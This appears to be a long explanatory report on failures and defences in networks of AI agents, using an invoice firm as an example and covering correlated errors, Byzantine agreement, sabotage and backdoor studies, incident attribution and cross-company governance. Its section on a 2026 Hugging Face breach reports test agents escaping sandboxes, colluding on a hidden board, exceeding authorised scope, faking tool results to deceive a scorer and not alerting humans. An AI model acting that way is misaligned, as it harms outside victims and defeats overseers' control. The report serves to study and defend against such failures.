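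Kohli calculates a panel's effective number of independent votes as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models at the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People also disagree about many of these questions, so the correlation may be lower on tasks with clearer answers.

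Models can fail together even on mathematics problems, which have clear answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them missed the same 17 of 330 problems. A vote can't select a correct answer that no model gave, so no vote among these models could have scored above 94.8%.

Chen also proves that the correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. All three might be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. A firm should therefore use test cases with known answers to count how often its checking models are all wrong together.

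A vote among models can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%.

Checkers can still be useful when they tend to fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures traced back to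 hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, slightly more than the average single program, because a majority vote doesn't remove a bug that two of the three programs share.

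### Common causes in AI networks

Checkers in a network of agents can share several things that make them fail together:

- **The model.** *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which one instance of a model handed work to another. Both failed on 90% of the tasks where either did. Switching to a different model reduced the link, but switching only the vendor did not. More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).
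- **The prompt or specification.** A coding agent that misreads a specification may write a program and tests that agree with each other and are both wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent can inherit the misreading from the first one's code or notes.
- **The data source.** Five agents that compare an invoice with the same supplier record will all accept a false number in it.
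- **The supplier.** A firm might use five companies' models but reach them all through one program, such as LiteLLM. Malware in that program would then threaten all five.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of changing the model and changing the data source. In the simulation, agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing someone's access rights. A small model checked each proposal against data that might be out of date, and then a second check followed. The action went ahead only if both checks approved it. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that passed.

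| Second check | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The first check alone approved 75.0% of the unsafe actions, and asking the same model again about the same data barely helped. Adding a new data source helped much more than adding a new model. The benchmark favours that result because out-of-date data caused many of its faults. When every source was out of date, even adding a different model with a different source left 41.4% of unsafe actions approved. The advantage of a new source also disappeared in a test with financial tables, which the small models could not judge reliably.

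For the invoice firm, a second checker should compare the account number with the signed contract, even if it runs on the same model as the first.

The evidence can also change after the last check. In a live test, Zheng and colleagues altered a database between the check and the action, and every method that relied only on the models' verdicts made the same 12 unsafe changes. A rule inside the database that tested all the conditions at the moment of the change allowed none of them. The bank's list of approved accounts gives similar protection if the bank checks the list as it sends the money.

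### The Byzantine generals problem

The voting arithmetic depends on each checker giving everyone the same answer. An agent with a Byzantine fault might tell one colleague that an invoice is genuine and another that it is false. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many members a group needs to reach agreement despite such faults.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

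If one of three generals is a traitor, the group cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports that he heard "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

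A commander and three lieutenants can agree on a plan even if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true orders and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three orders and so make the same decision, retreating if there is no majority.

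A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger groups to the case of three generals. If six members could tolerate two traitors, three generals could tolerate one by each playing the parts of two members, which is impossible. Seven members can tolerate two traitors, but tolerating three takes ten.

The bound applies to unsigned messages. If every message carries a signature that nobody can forge, a traitor can't misreport what the commander said, and loyal members can agree no matter how many traitors there are. The invoice firm could also have one trusted program collect a single vote from each checker and count the votes. This prevents a checker from telling different colleagues different things, but the firm then depends completely on that program.

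### Why agents fit the theorem poorly

The theorem for unsigned messages assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that recipients know who sent them, and that everyone can tell when a message is missing. Engineers can largely meet these conditions with ordinary software. The assumption that loyal members follow the procedure exactly is harder to meet. Lamport and colleagues also note that majority voting requires all working processors to produce the same output from the same input. Two honest language models may read the same invoice and reach different conclusions, or express the same conclusion in different words.

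The number of traitors may not stay below f either, because one agent can persuade others during the discussion, and a common cause can turn all seven members into traitors at once. Even a perfect procedure guarantees only that loyal members use the same information, so if the supplier record contains a false account number, they can all agree on it.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models could agree on a number when they had no stake in which number it was. The agents, running on two small Qwen models, exchanged proposals for up to 50 rounds. Without traitors, they reached valid agreement in 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger model succeeded 75.4% of the time when its instructions did not mention traitors, but 59.1% when they included a warning that traitors might exist.

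When the researchers added traitors, the group usually ran out of time instead of agreeing on a wrong number. For the invoice firm, that would mean late payments more often than false ones. The traitors could not send different messages to different agents, so the test left out the hardest part of the Byzantine problem. Larger models would probably do better, but the firm can avoid much of the difficulty by having each agent answer only "approve" or "hold" and letting ordinary code run the vote.

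Some tests seem to beat the theorem because they try only some behaviours, while the theorem concerns a guarantee against any behaviour. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports good results with 85.7% of agents faulty, using a vote that gives more weight to confident answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) argues that this weighting relies on malicious agents reporting their confidence honestly.

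### Faulty agents in different teams

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. In each system they made one agent faulty by rewriting its role description so that it made subtle errors or by altering its messages. On a 100-point scale, performance fell by an average of 23.7 points in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5 points in flat teams, where agents talk as equals, and by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent compares several answers.

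The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams (12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault), so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. The "challenger" was an instruction that let every agent question the work it received. The "inspector" was an extra agent that read and corrected all messages. The table shows the share of programming problems that a linear team of three solved. Without any faults, the team solved 76.2%.

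| Defence | Faulty role description | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenger | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 75.0% | 73.8% |

Using both recovered 96.4% of the loss from the faulty role description. But an inspector that can rewrite every message would be very dangerous if somebody corrupted it. Checkers can also accept what they read too easily. In one case, the agents detected a bug in code but accepted the same code once it included a comment that the bug had been corrected.

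Later work suggests that linear teams did badly because nobody corrected the result. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) told the programmer in a linear team to insert subtle bugs. With the largest Qwen model they tested, the share of problems solved fell from 97.6% to 43.9%. When they added a reviewer and a fixer at the end of the line, the team solved 97.0% of problems with the saboteur and 97.6% without.

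Every agent in that team ran on the same model, yet the fixer could repair the damage. The sabotage came from the programmer's instructions, which the fixer did not share. The problems were short and the saboteur did not adapt to the reviewer, so real projects may be harder to protect.

Another 2026 study, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues), reversed Huang and colleagues' ranking. The researchers left the agents unchanged but dropped, delayed, shortened or altered the messages between them. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for linear teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. However, "flat" here meant a chain with an extra path that carried the worker's original evidence straight to the agent making the final decision. The faults did not affect that path, so the test design accounted for part of the flat teams' advantage.

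The two rankings are compatible, because in both studies the most robust team was the one whose deciding agent could see more than one version of the work. This is another reason to send the original invoice, along with the reading agent's summary, to whoever approves the payment. Zhou and colleagues found that when a shortened message led to a failure, the team had no immediate warning in 76.2% of cases. Having the original would let the approver notice that something was missing from the summary.

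### Redundancy and the source of compromise

Redundancy works best against insider error. If one clerk mistypes an account number and another independently copies it from the contract, they are unlikely to make the same mistake. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams became more resilient to random agent failures as the number of agents and links grew. Redundancy doesn't help if the mistake is in something all the checkers use, such as an ambiguous instruction about which invoices need a purchase order.

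Redundancy helps against deliberate corruption only while the insider controls a minority of the checkers. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that corrupt checkers always vote for the wrong answer and that each honest checker is independently wrong 10% of the time.

| Corrupt checkers out of five | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One | 5.2% |
| Two | 27.1% |
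| Three or more | 100% |

Even a compromised minority can do a lot of damage, because it can win a vote when only one or two honest voters make mistakes. As with approval by two people, separate control of the voters matters more than the number of votes.

If every checker reads the hostile text in an attack, that text can mislead all of them at once. Using different models makes the attack harder, but an attacker may find wording that works on several of them. It is safer if at least one checker never sees the invoice's text and compares only the extracted account number with the contract.

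Contamination can make independent checkers depend on one another. If the agents discuss an invoice before voting, one compromised agent may change the others' votes. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping the agents' memories separate and having each agent submit its vote before it sees the others'. Redundancy then helps until the fault reaches a majority of the agents.

Voting gives almost no protection against a poisoned component that all the checkers share. If five agents run on the same backdoored model and an invoice contains the trigger, all five may approve it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that, in software security, a model that writes, defends and tests a program may miss the same flaw at every stage. A fixer with honest instructions could undo the sabotage in McAllister and colleagues' experiment, but a fixer with the same backdoor might not.

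Models from different developers are better, though poisoned web pages could enter several developers' training data. The firm should also keep a check that uses no model, such as the bank's list of approved accounts.

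## Telling the sources apart after an incident

When the invoice firm finds a payment in the wrong account, it doesn't yet know whether a clerk made a mistake, an administrator stole the money, a stranger sent a hostile invoice or the supplier's billing agent was corrupted. The next step depends on the cause. If a clerk pasted the wrong number, the firm should ask her what else she changed that day. If an administrator stole the money, the firm should revoke his access before questioning him. If it was an attack, the firm has to search its other invoices for the same hostile text. If the supplier's agent was contaminated, the firm has to stop accepting the supplier's messages and warn the supplier.

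A wrong guess about the source can make things worse. A firm that mistakes theft for an honest mistake may ask the thief to correct the record. Treating an honest mistake as theft teaches staff not to report their errors. Until it knows which of the four sources is responsible, the firm can hold payments to the account and copy the logs, the agents' memory and their instructions to storage that its own administrators can't alter, since these steps are right in every case.

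### Four tests

Investigators can start by asking who was entitled to make the change that led to the failure. The paying agent was entitled to pay, so they have to trace who changed the account number. This narrows the possible sources but doesn't identify the culprit for certain, because a thief may have used a clerk's password.

Whether a person hid a change while making it helps to separate a mistake from a theft. The employee who made the second change to Grok's instructions, for example, got round a review. Deleting an email afterwards is weaker evidence, since a clerk embarrassed by a mistake may do the same.

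Suppose the firm starts out thinking a mistake is four times as likely as a theft, and that people hide 5% of mistakes and 60% of thefts. Finding that someone hid the change multiplies the odds of theft by 12, from 1:4 to 3:1. The firm should now suspect theft, but if it accused the person, there would still be a one in four chance that they had only made a mistake.

In a replay, investigators give the original inputs to an isolated copy of the system as it was during the incident, with payments switched off, and then to a copy of the last approved version. If only the first copy tries to misdirect the payment, someone changed the system between the two versions. If both do, the cause is probably in the inputs. However, a backdoor present in both versions can produce the same result if the inputs contain its trigger. Trying the inputs on another developer's model may help, since malicious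 instructions often work on several models, while a backdoor's trigger should work only on the model that has the backdoor.

One clean replay is weak evidence against a fault, because models vary from run to run. If the fault occurs in 20% of runs, it takes 14 replays to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Investigators also need everything the agent could read at the time, including its memory and tool replies. Baek and colleagues list incomplete records of this state as one obstacle to reproducing studies of agent security.

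The remaining test is to remove a connection and observe how the failure changes. Yang and colleagues distinguish three results. If the failure continues much as before, it merely happened to occur in a network. If it becomes rarer or less harmful, the connection amplified it. If it disappears, it arose from the combination of agents. Some failures, such as collusion, exist only between agents, so removing the relationship leaves nothing to measure.

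Cutting a link can also lead investigators to the wrong source. If the firm disconnects the reading agent, all payments will stop, including the misdirected ones, whether or not that agent was the source. It is better to keep the link and replace the agent's messages with correct ones. The table gives the usual result of each test.

| Source | Authority to make the change | Hidden at the time | Fault occurs in the last approved version | Fault remains after replacing a neighbour's messages |
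|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider error | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Deliberate corruption | Often | Usually | No, unless that version is corrupt too | Yes |
| Adversarial attack | No | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Contamination | Varies | Varies | Yes | No |

### Provenance graphs

A firm can use its provenance records to trace contamination back to its source as well as forwards. In a provenance graph of these records, an arrow runs from each message, file or version of instructions to whatever a person or agent produced after reading it. After a wrong payment, investigators follow the arrows backwards from the payment to the approval, and from there to the invoice and the supplier record.

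Investigators look for an item that is wrong even though everything it came from was right, because the fault entered there. If a clerk copied a number from a correct contract and her record is wrong, she made a mistake or lied. If the number was already wrong when it arrived from outside, the cause is an attack or contamination, and the investigators have to ask the sender for the rest of the graph.

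An arrow in the graph doesn't prove that one item caused the next, since both may have come from a third item that nobody recorded. An arrow can also be missing because two agents used a channel the operators didn't know about. The graph is most useful for choosing which replays to run.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret text as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed-off environments without direct internet access. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it gives customers in order to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

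Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer OpenAI technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, and spent six days at OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | Event |
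|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in a shared service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity brings the shared service down. Staff rebuild it, which also erases the board |
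| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and build a new board |
| 10–11 July | Agents find exposed login credentials and enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop running, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the agents |

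The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

To the victim, this looked like an ordinary outside attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by autonomous agents running on an unknown model, which the company had reported to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Neither company could have identified the source from its own records alone.

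### The message board

Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the new board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for information about the automated scorer. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the secret text for any task without doing the task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

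Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that the work was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI describes another that paused because nobody had asked it to touch Hugging Face. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A few agents declined to take part. None of them tried to alert a human, and very few considered it.

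### What the records could show

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the board. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

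The agents had also faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. These fakes were small tests of a method for deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, but they can't rule out subtler fakes, so the investigators couldn't fully trust the logs.

The board also shows how the order of events can mislead. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it. About five hours later another agent set up its own, and from a log of actions alone it would seem to have copied the first. Its reasoning shows that it was trying to deal with an overcrowded board, and the investigators believe it had the idea independently. A later agent did copy the practice and wrote that it was doing so, but the two cases would look alike without the agents' written reasoning.

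The investigators had too much material to read without AI, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. A different model would have been more independent. Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company used an open model on its own computers.

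### Sorting the causes

Several things had to go wrong, and they don't all belong to one source.

The isolation was weak because all the sandboxes could reach one shared service, which supplied software and had internet access. Agents could leave notes there using the access OpenAI had given them. To reach the internet, they also had to exploit flaws that nobody knew about, so it is harder to blame the designers for that part. If designers believed a poor design was safe, that is an insider error.

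The staff decisions were insider errors too. The people who responded on 27 June knew about the board and let the test run. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, so they fixed the damaged service and restarted the tests. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing what had happened. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post published the same day says "should have".

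Weaknesses in outside services made the intrusion easier. Users had left working credentials on public pages, and Hugging Face's software had flaws. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* adds that one stolen credential gave broad privileges across several systems, and that Hugging Face's tools detected an attack but did not alert a person in time. These weaknesses explain how the agents got as far as they did, but not why they attempted the intrusion.

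Contamination is the spread of goals between agents. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in, most of them quickly. But many already had a motive. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 gave an interest in the scorer as a reason and 21 gave a wish to help peers or the group. The board seems to have turned their shared motive into a joint plan.

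Nobody has reported running the same test with the board blocked, but the rebuild in early July did something similar by accident. It erased the board, and agents made another within two days. The connection therefore amplified the behaviour but was not its only cause. However, the research model had been in training while the first board existed, and may have picked up the habit there. But an agent working alone had tried to get round the internet restriction on 8 May, before the first message on any board.

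A clearer case of contamination came on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. They did not need to be persuaded by a message, and the agents that left the key may have stopped running days before.

Impossible tasks also played a part. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. But agents with more room to reason were also more likely to find the board, and hard tasks tend to use more reasoning, so the two effects are difficult to separate from these figures.

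### OpenAI's response

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July and cut the sandboxes off from the shared service. By 23 July it had locked away the research model's weights. It has since added separate layers of network isolation, so that breaking into one service should no longer give access to the internet.

The change to staff procedure may matter most. OpenAI now expects staff responding to a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The test on 27 June continued because nobody thought it needed to stop. Under the new rule, somebody would have to show that it was safe to continue. The company is also defining who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning during training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

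OpenAI is building training exercises that reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and others that teach it to distrust instructions from unauthorised peers. This work is still planned or at an early stage, and OpenAI has not shown how well the training holds up over a run of several days.

### Human failure or misaligned AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Commentators disagree about whether this describes what happened in July.

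Many security specialists blame people rather than the AI for the incident. Cris Thomas of Semgrep told Infosecurity Magazine that the AI "didn't rent the servers, design the experiment, lower the guardrails". The security company Bitdefender blames OpenAI for isolating its test badly, and a writer at WeLiveSecurity calls the incident a human failure to control the agents. The critic Klingebiel, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thinks the phrase "it went rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model.

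Newport, a computer scientist, says there was no rogue agent, because systems built for ExploitGym are designed to break into servers. The transcripts are evidence against this, because each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw in one program, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. TheZvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* argues that better infrastructure will not be enough as models improve, and that developers don't yet know how to fix the training that produces such behaviour. Justin Cappos says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train them not to.

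These positions conflict less than their proponents suggest. Thomas and Bitdefender are mostly concerned with who should be responsible for the damage, and it is hard to see who that could be other than OpenAI. The others are concerned with what caused the behaviour. A company can be fully responsible for a model that is also misaligned.

### Is spontaneous misbehaviour a fifth source?

The incident doesn't fit any of the four sources well. Nobody has reported that anyone tampered with the research model, so it wasn't deliberate corruption. No outsider supplied hostile text to start it, and the first agents to break the rules had no compromised neighbour to learn from. That leaves insider error, which can include an agent's own mistakes. The agents did make mistakes, notably about the scorer, but an agent that writes that an action is out of scope and then takes it has not made an honest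 mistake about its permission.

One reason to add a fifth source, spontaneous misbehaviour by an uncorrupted model, is that the usual safeguards miss it. The model's hash matches the approved one, and a filter for hostile text finds none in the task. A review of recent changes could also find nothing. Monitoring the agent's reasoning and actions, giving it a safe way to give up, and changing its training do help. The fault can also survive a repair, as it did when OpenAI rebuilt the shared service and the agents started misbehaving again. OpenAI was not the only company affected. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

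The case for calling it developer error rests on OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a good score, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Such probing became more frequent over a training run. On this view, the compromise began with people who set up the rewards badly, and it was called "spontaneous" only because nobody had traced it back to them.

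The setting also mattered a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In early experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Running it without those protections therefore looks like the decisive error, although they were needed because the model already had a tendency to attack, which they suppressed but did not remove. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it used.

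Whether to classify spontaneous misbehaviour as developer error depends on whose system is under examination, as it does with contamination. For OpenAI, developer error is a useful description, because OpenAI can change the rewards, the tests and the rules for stopping them. The invoice firm can't change any of these. Suppose its paying agent can't match an invoice to any order and invents an order so that it can finish the job. No one at the firm made a mistake and no one attacked it, so telling staff to be more careful would achieve nothing. For a firm that uses a model somebody else trained, spontaneous misbehaviour should therefore be listed as a separate source. The firm would first narrow the agent's permissions, let it hand invoices it can't match to a clerk and report the case to the developer.

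A firm could easily blame the model itself for every failure it can't explain. An undiscovered backdoor, or an instruction that reached the agent through a channel nobody had mapped, would look much the same from outside. The firm should therefore blame the model only after it has checked the weights against the approved hash, if it can get them, replayed the inputs and replaced the messages from neighbouring agents. If the agent still invents orders when every input is sound, and does so more often when the task can't be done, the model itself is the most likely cause.

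## Oversight when connected systems have different owners

During the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out of its servers, but only OpenAI could switch them off. OpenAI couldn't repair Hugging Face's servers, and each company held only part of the record. In any network that crosses company boundaries, nobody can see the whole path of a message, stop every agent, or order all the owners to restore their agents' memory from a clean copy.

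Actions are also harder to undo. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a deal with another company or sent it data, the agent's owner can't reverse this alone. The owner has to rely on the other company's cooperation, a contract or the courts, all of which are far slower than the agents.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues divide networks into three tiers, according to the minimum rules that bind any two agents that interact:

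- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent and can inspect, change or stop any of them.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules. Each governs its own agents, and a contract or a shared platform's terms govern what passes between them.
- **Open environments:** agents deal with strangers, and no central authority sets rules for them all.

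The federated tier has been compared to air travel. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow the same international rules.

The tier depends on whom a firm's agents deal with, not on how capable they are, and one firm can work in all three. For example, the invoice firm governs its own four agents, might connect them to a regular supplier's billing agent under a contract, and accepts email from anyone. A firm can change tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a service designed for human customers may leave the singular tier when a customer sends an AI agent to use it.

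### Which measures survive

The table shows the main measures against each source of compromise at each tier, and who can apply them.

| Source | One owner | Several owners, agreed rules | No central authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider error | The owner limits permissions, reviews changes and rolls them back | Each owner does this for its own agents. The agreement can add a delay before payments become final | The firm can limit only its own agents |
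| Deliberate corruption | The owner splits approvals and has an outsider keep the logs | Each owner does this on its own side. The agreement can require audits and joint tests | The firm can check signatures but can't audit a stranger |
| Adversarial attack | The owner filters inputs and restricts what agents can do with them | Each owner does the same. The platform can label data with its source | The firm treats every message as potentially hostile |
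| Contamination | The owner pauses all the agents and cleans them together | Each owner can cut its own links. The platform can suspend a member and warn the rest | The firm can cut its own links, but nobody can order a clean-up |

Measures against outside attacks lose the least effectiveness when connected systems have different owners, because a firm applies most of them to its own inputs and actions. The bank's list of approved accounts works the same way whether a malicious invoice comes from a partner or a stranger.

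Divided ownership weakens measures against contamination the most, because pausing every agent before cleaning any of them requires someone with authority over all of them. Reid and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter a tool that many companies' agents use and reach dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another within hours. The tool's publisher could withdraw it, but each organisation would still have to find out what its own agents had done with the tool's output.

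Separate ownership can also lead to honest mistakes. Two companies may both use a field called "authorised", but one uses it to mean that a manager has approved an invoice and the other uses it to mean that the bank may release the money. Each agent would follow its own company's rules correctly, and the payment would still be wrong. A shared message format doesn't prevent this unless the companies also agree on what the fields mean.

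### A payment through another company's agent

Suppose the invoice firm replaces its own paying agent with one that belongs to a payments company. A false account number gets into the firm's supplier record, the checking agent approves an invoice, and the payments company's agent sends the money to a fraudster.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice firm | The email, the supplier record and its own agents' messages | Its own agents, and the paying agent's permission to use its bank account |
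| Payments company | The approval, the payment and other customers' payments to the same account | The paying agent and any keys it has passed on |
| Bank | The payment and the receiving account | Further payments |
| Real supplier | Its own invoice and the missing money | Nothing in either company's system |

The supplier will probably notice first, when the payment is overdue. The payments company could notice sooner if several customers suddenly start paying the same new account, a pattern no single customer can see. A clerk at the firm is less likely to spot the problem. The clerk cannot see into the payments company's system, and Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that show one agent's stated aim but hide the tools other agents will use to carry it out.

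The firm must tell the bank at once, because the money may still be recoverable. It must also tell the payments company, whose agent may have stored the false number, and the real supplier, whose name the fraudster may be using elsewhere. Only the payments company knows which of its other customers to warn.

The firm can revoke the permission it gave, but it can't reset the paying agent or cancel keys that agent has given to others. The firm's strongest protection is still its bank's list of approved accounts. The list doesn't protect the firm if the payments company first collects customers' money in its own account, because the firm's bank then doesn't see where the money finally goes. The firm should check whether the payments company does this before signing the contract.

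The firm will probably bear the loss at first, because it usually still owes the real supplier. If the checking agent approved the false account, the payments company can argue that it carried out a valid instruction. If the paying agent changed the number, the firm has a much better claim against the payments company. Each side needs the other's records to support its argument, so the contract should specify who pays if nobody can establish the cause. If the payments company never bears any of the loss, it has little financial reason to look for suspicious accounts.

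### Verifiable identity

A company needs to know whose agent it is dealing with before it can assign responsibility or withdraw access. One way to establish this is with a signed credential:

1. An issuer that both companies trust checks that the payments company exists.
2. The issuer signs a credential that links the company to its agent's public key and gives an expiry date.
3. When the agent connects, the firm's software sends it a random number. The agent signs the number with its private key.
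4. The firm's software checks both signatures and asks the issuer whether it has cancelled the credential.

The random number stops a thief from reusing an old reply. Some payment networks already identify agents. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks on both sides see when an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase.

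Reliable identities also make it harder for one party to pose as many. Researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Without reliable identities, votes and reputation scores among strangers' agents mean very little, because one person may control most of the agents.

A valid credential doesn't show that an agent is sound, and no measure fully solves this problem. Knowing the agent's identity helps the firm refuse it next time and hold its owner responsible, but in the meantime the firm has to rely on limits on what the agent may do to contain the damage.

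A central registry of identities would also be an attractive target. Anyone who took it over could create false agents or cancel real ones, and an outage could stop payments everywhere. Several independent issuers would reduce the damage from a single break-in, and a public log of every credential would help owners spot forgeries in their names. But Reid and colleagues note that without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everybody that a credential has been cancelled. They also found no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials for open environments, although the technical standards are mature.

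### Limits on delegated authority

A credential should be separate from a permission. The permission might allow the paying agent to pay one invoice before Friday, up to a set amount, to an account on the approved list. If the agent passes the task to a sub-agent, it should be able to narrow these limits but never widen them.

Spending limits can add up to more than the original limit even when each one is smaller. Suppose the firm lets the paying agent spend $10,000 a day, and the agent gives five sub-agents a limit of $4,000 each. Together the sub-agents could spend $20,000, so the bank or another shared service has to keep a running total of their spending.

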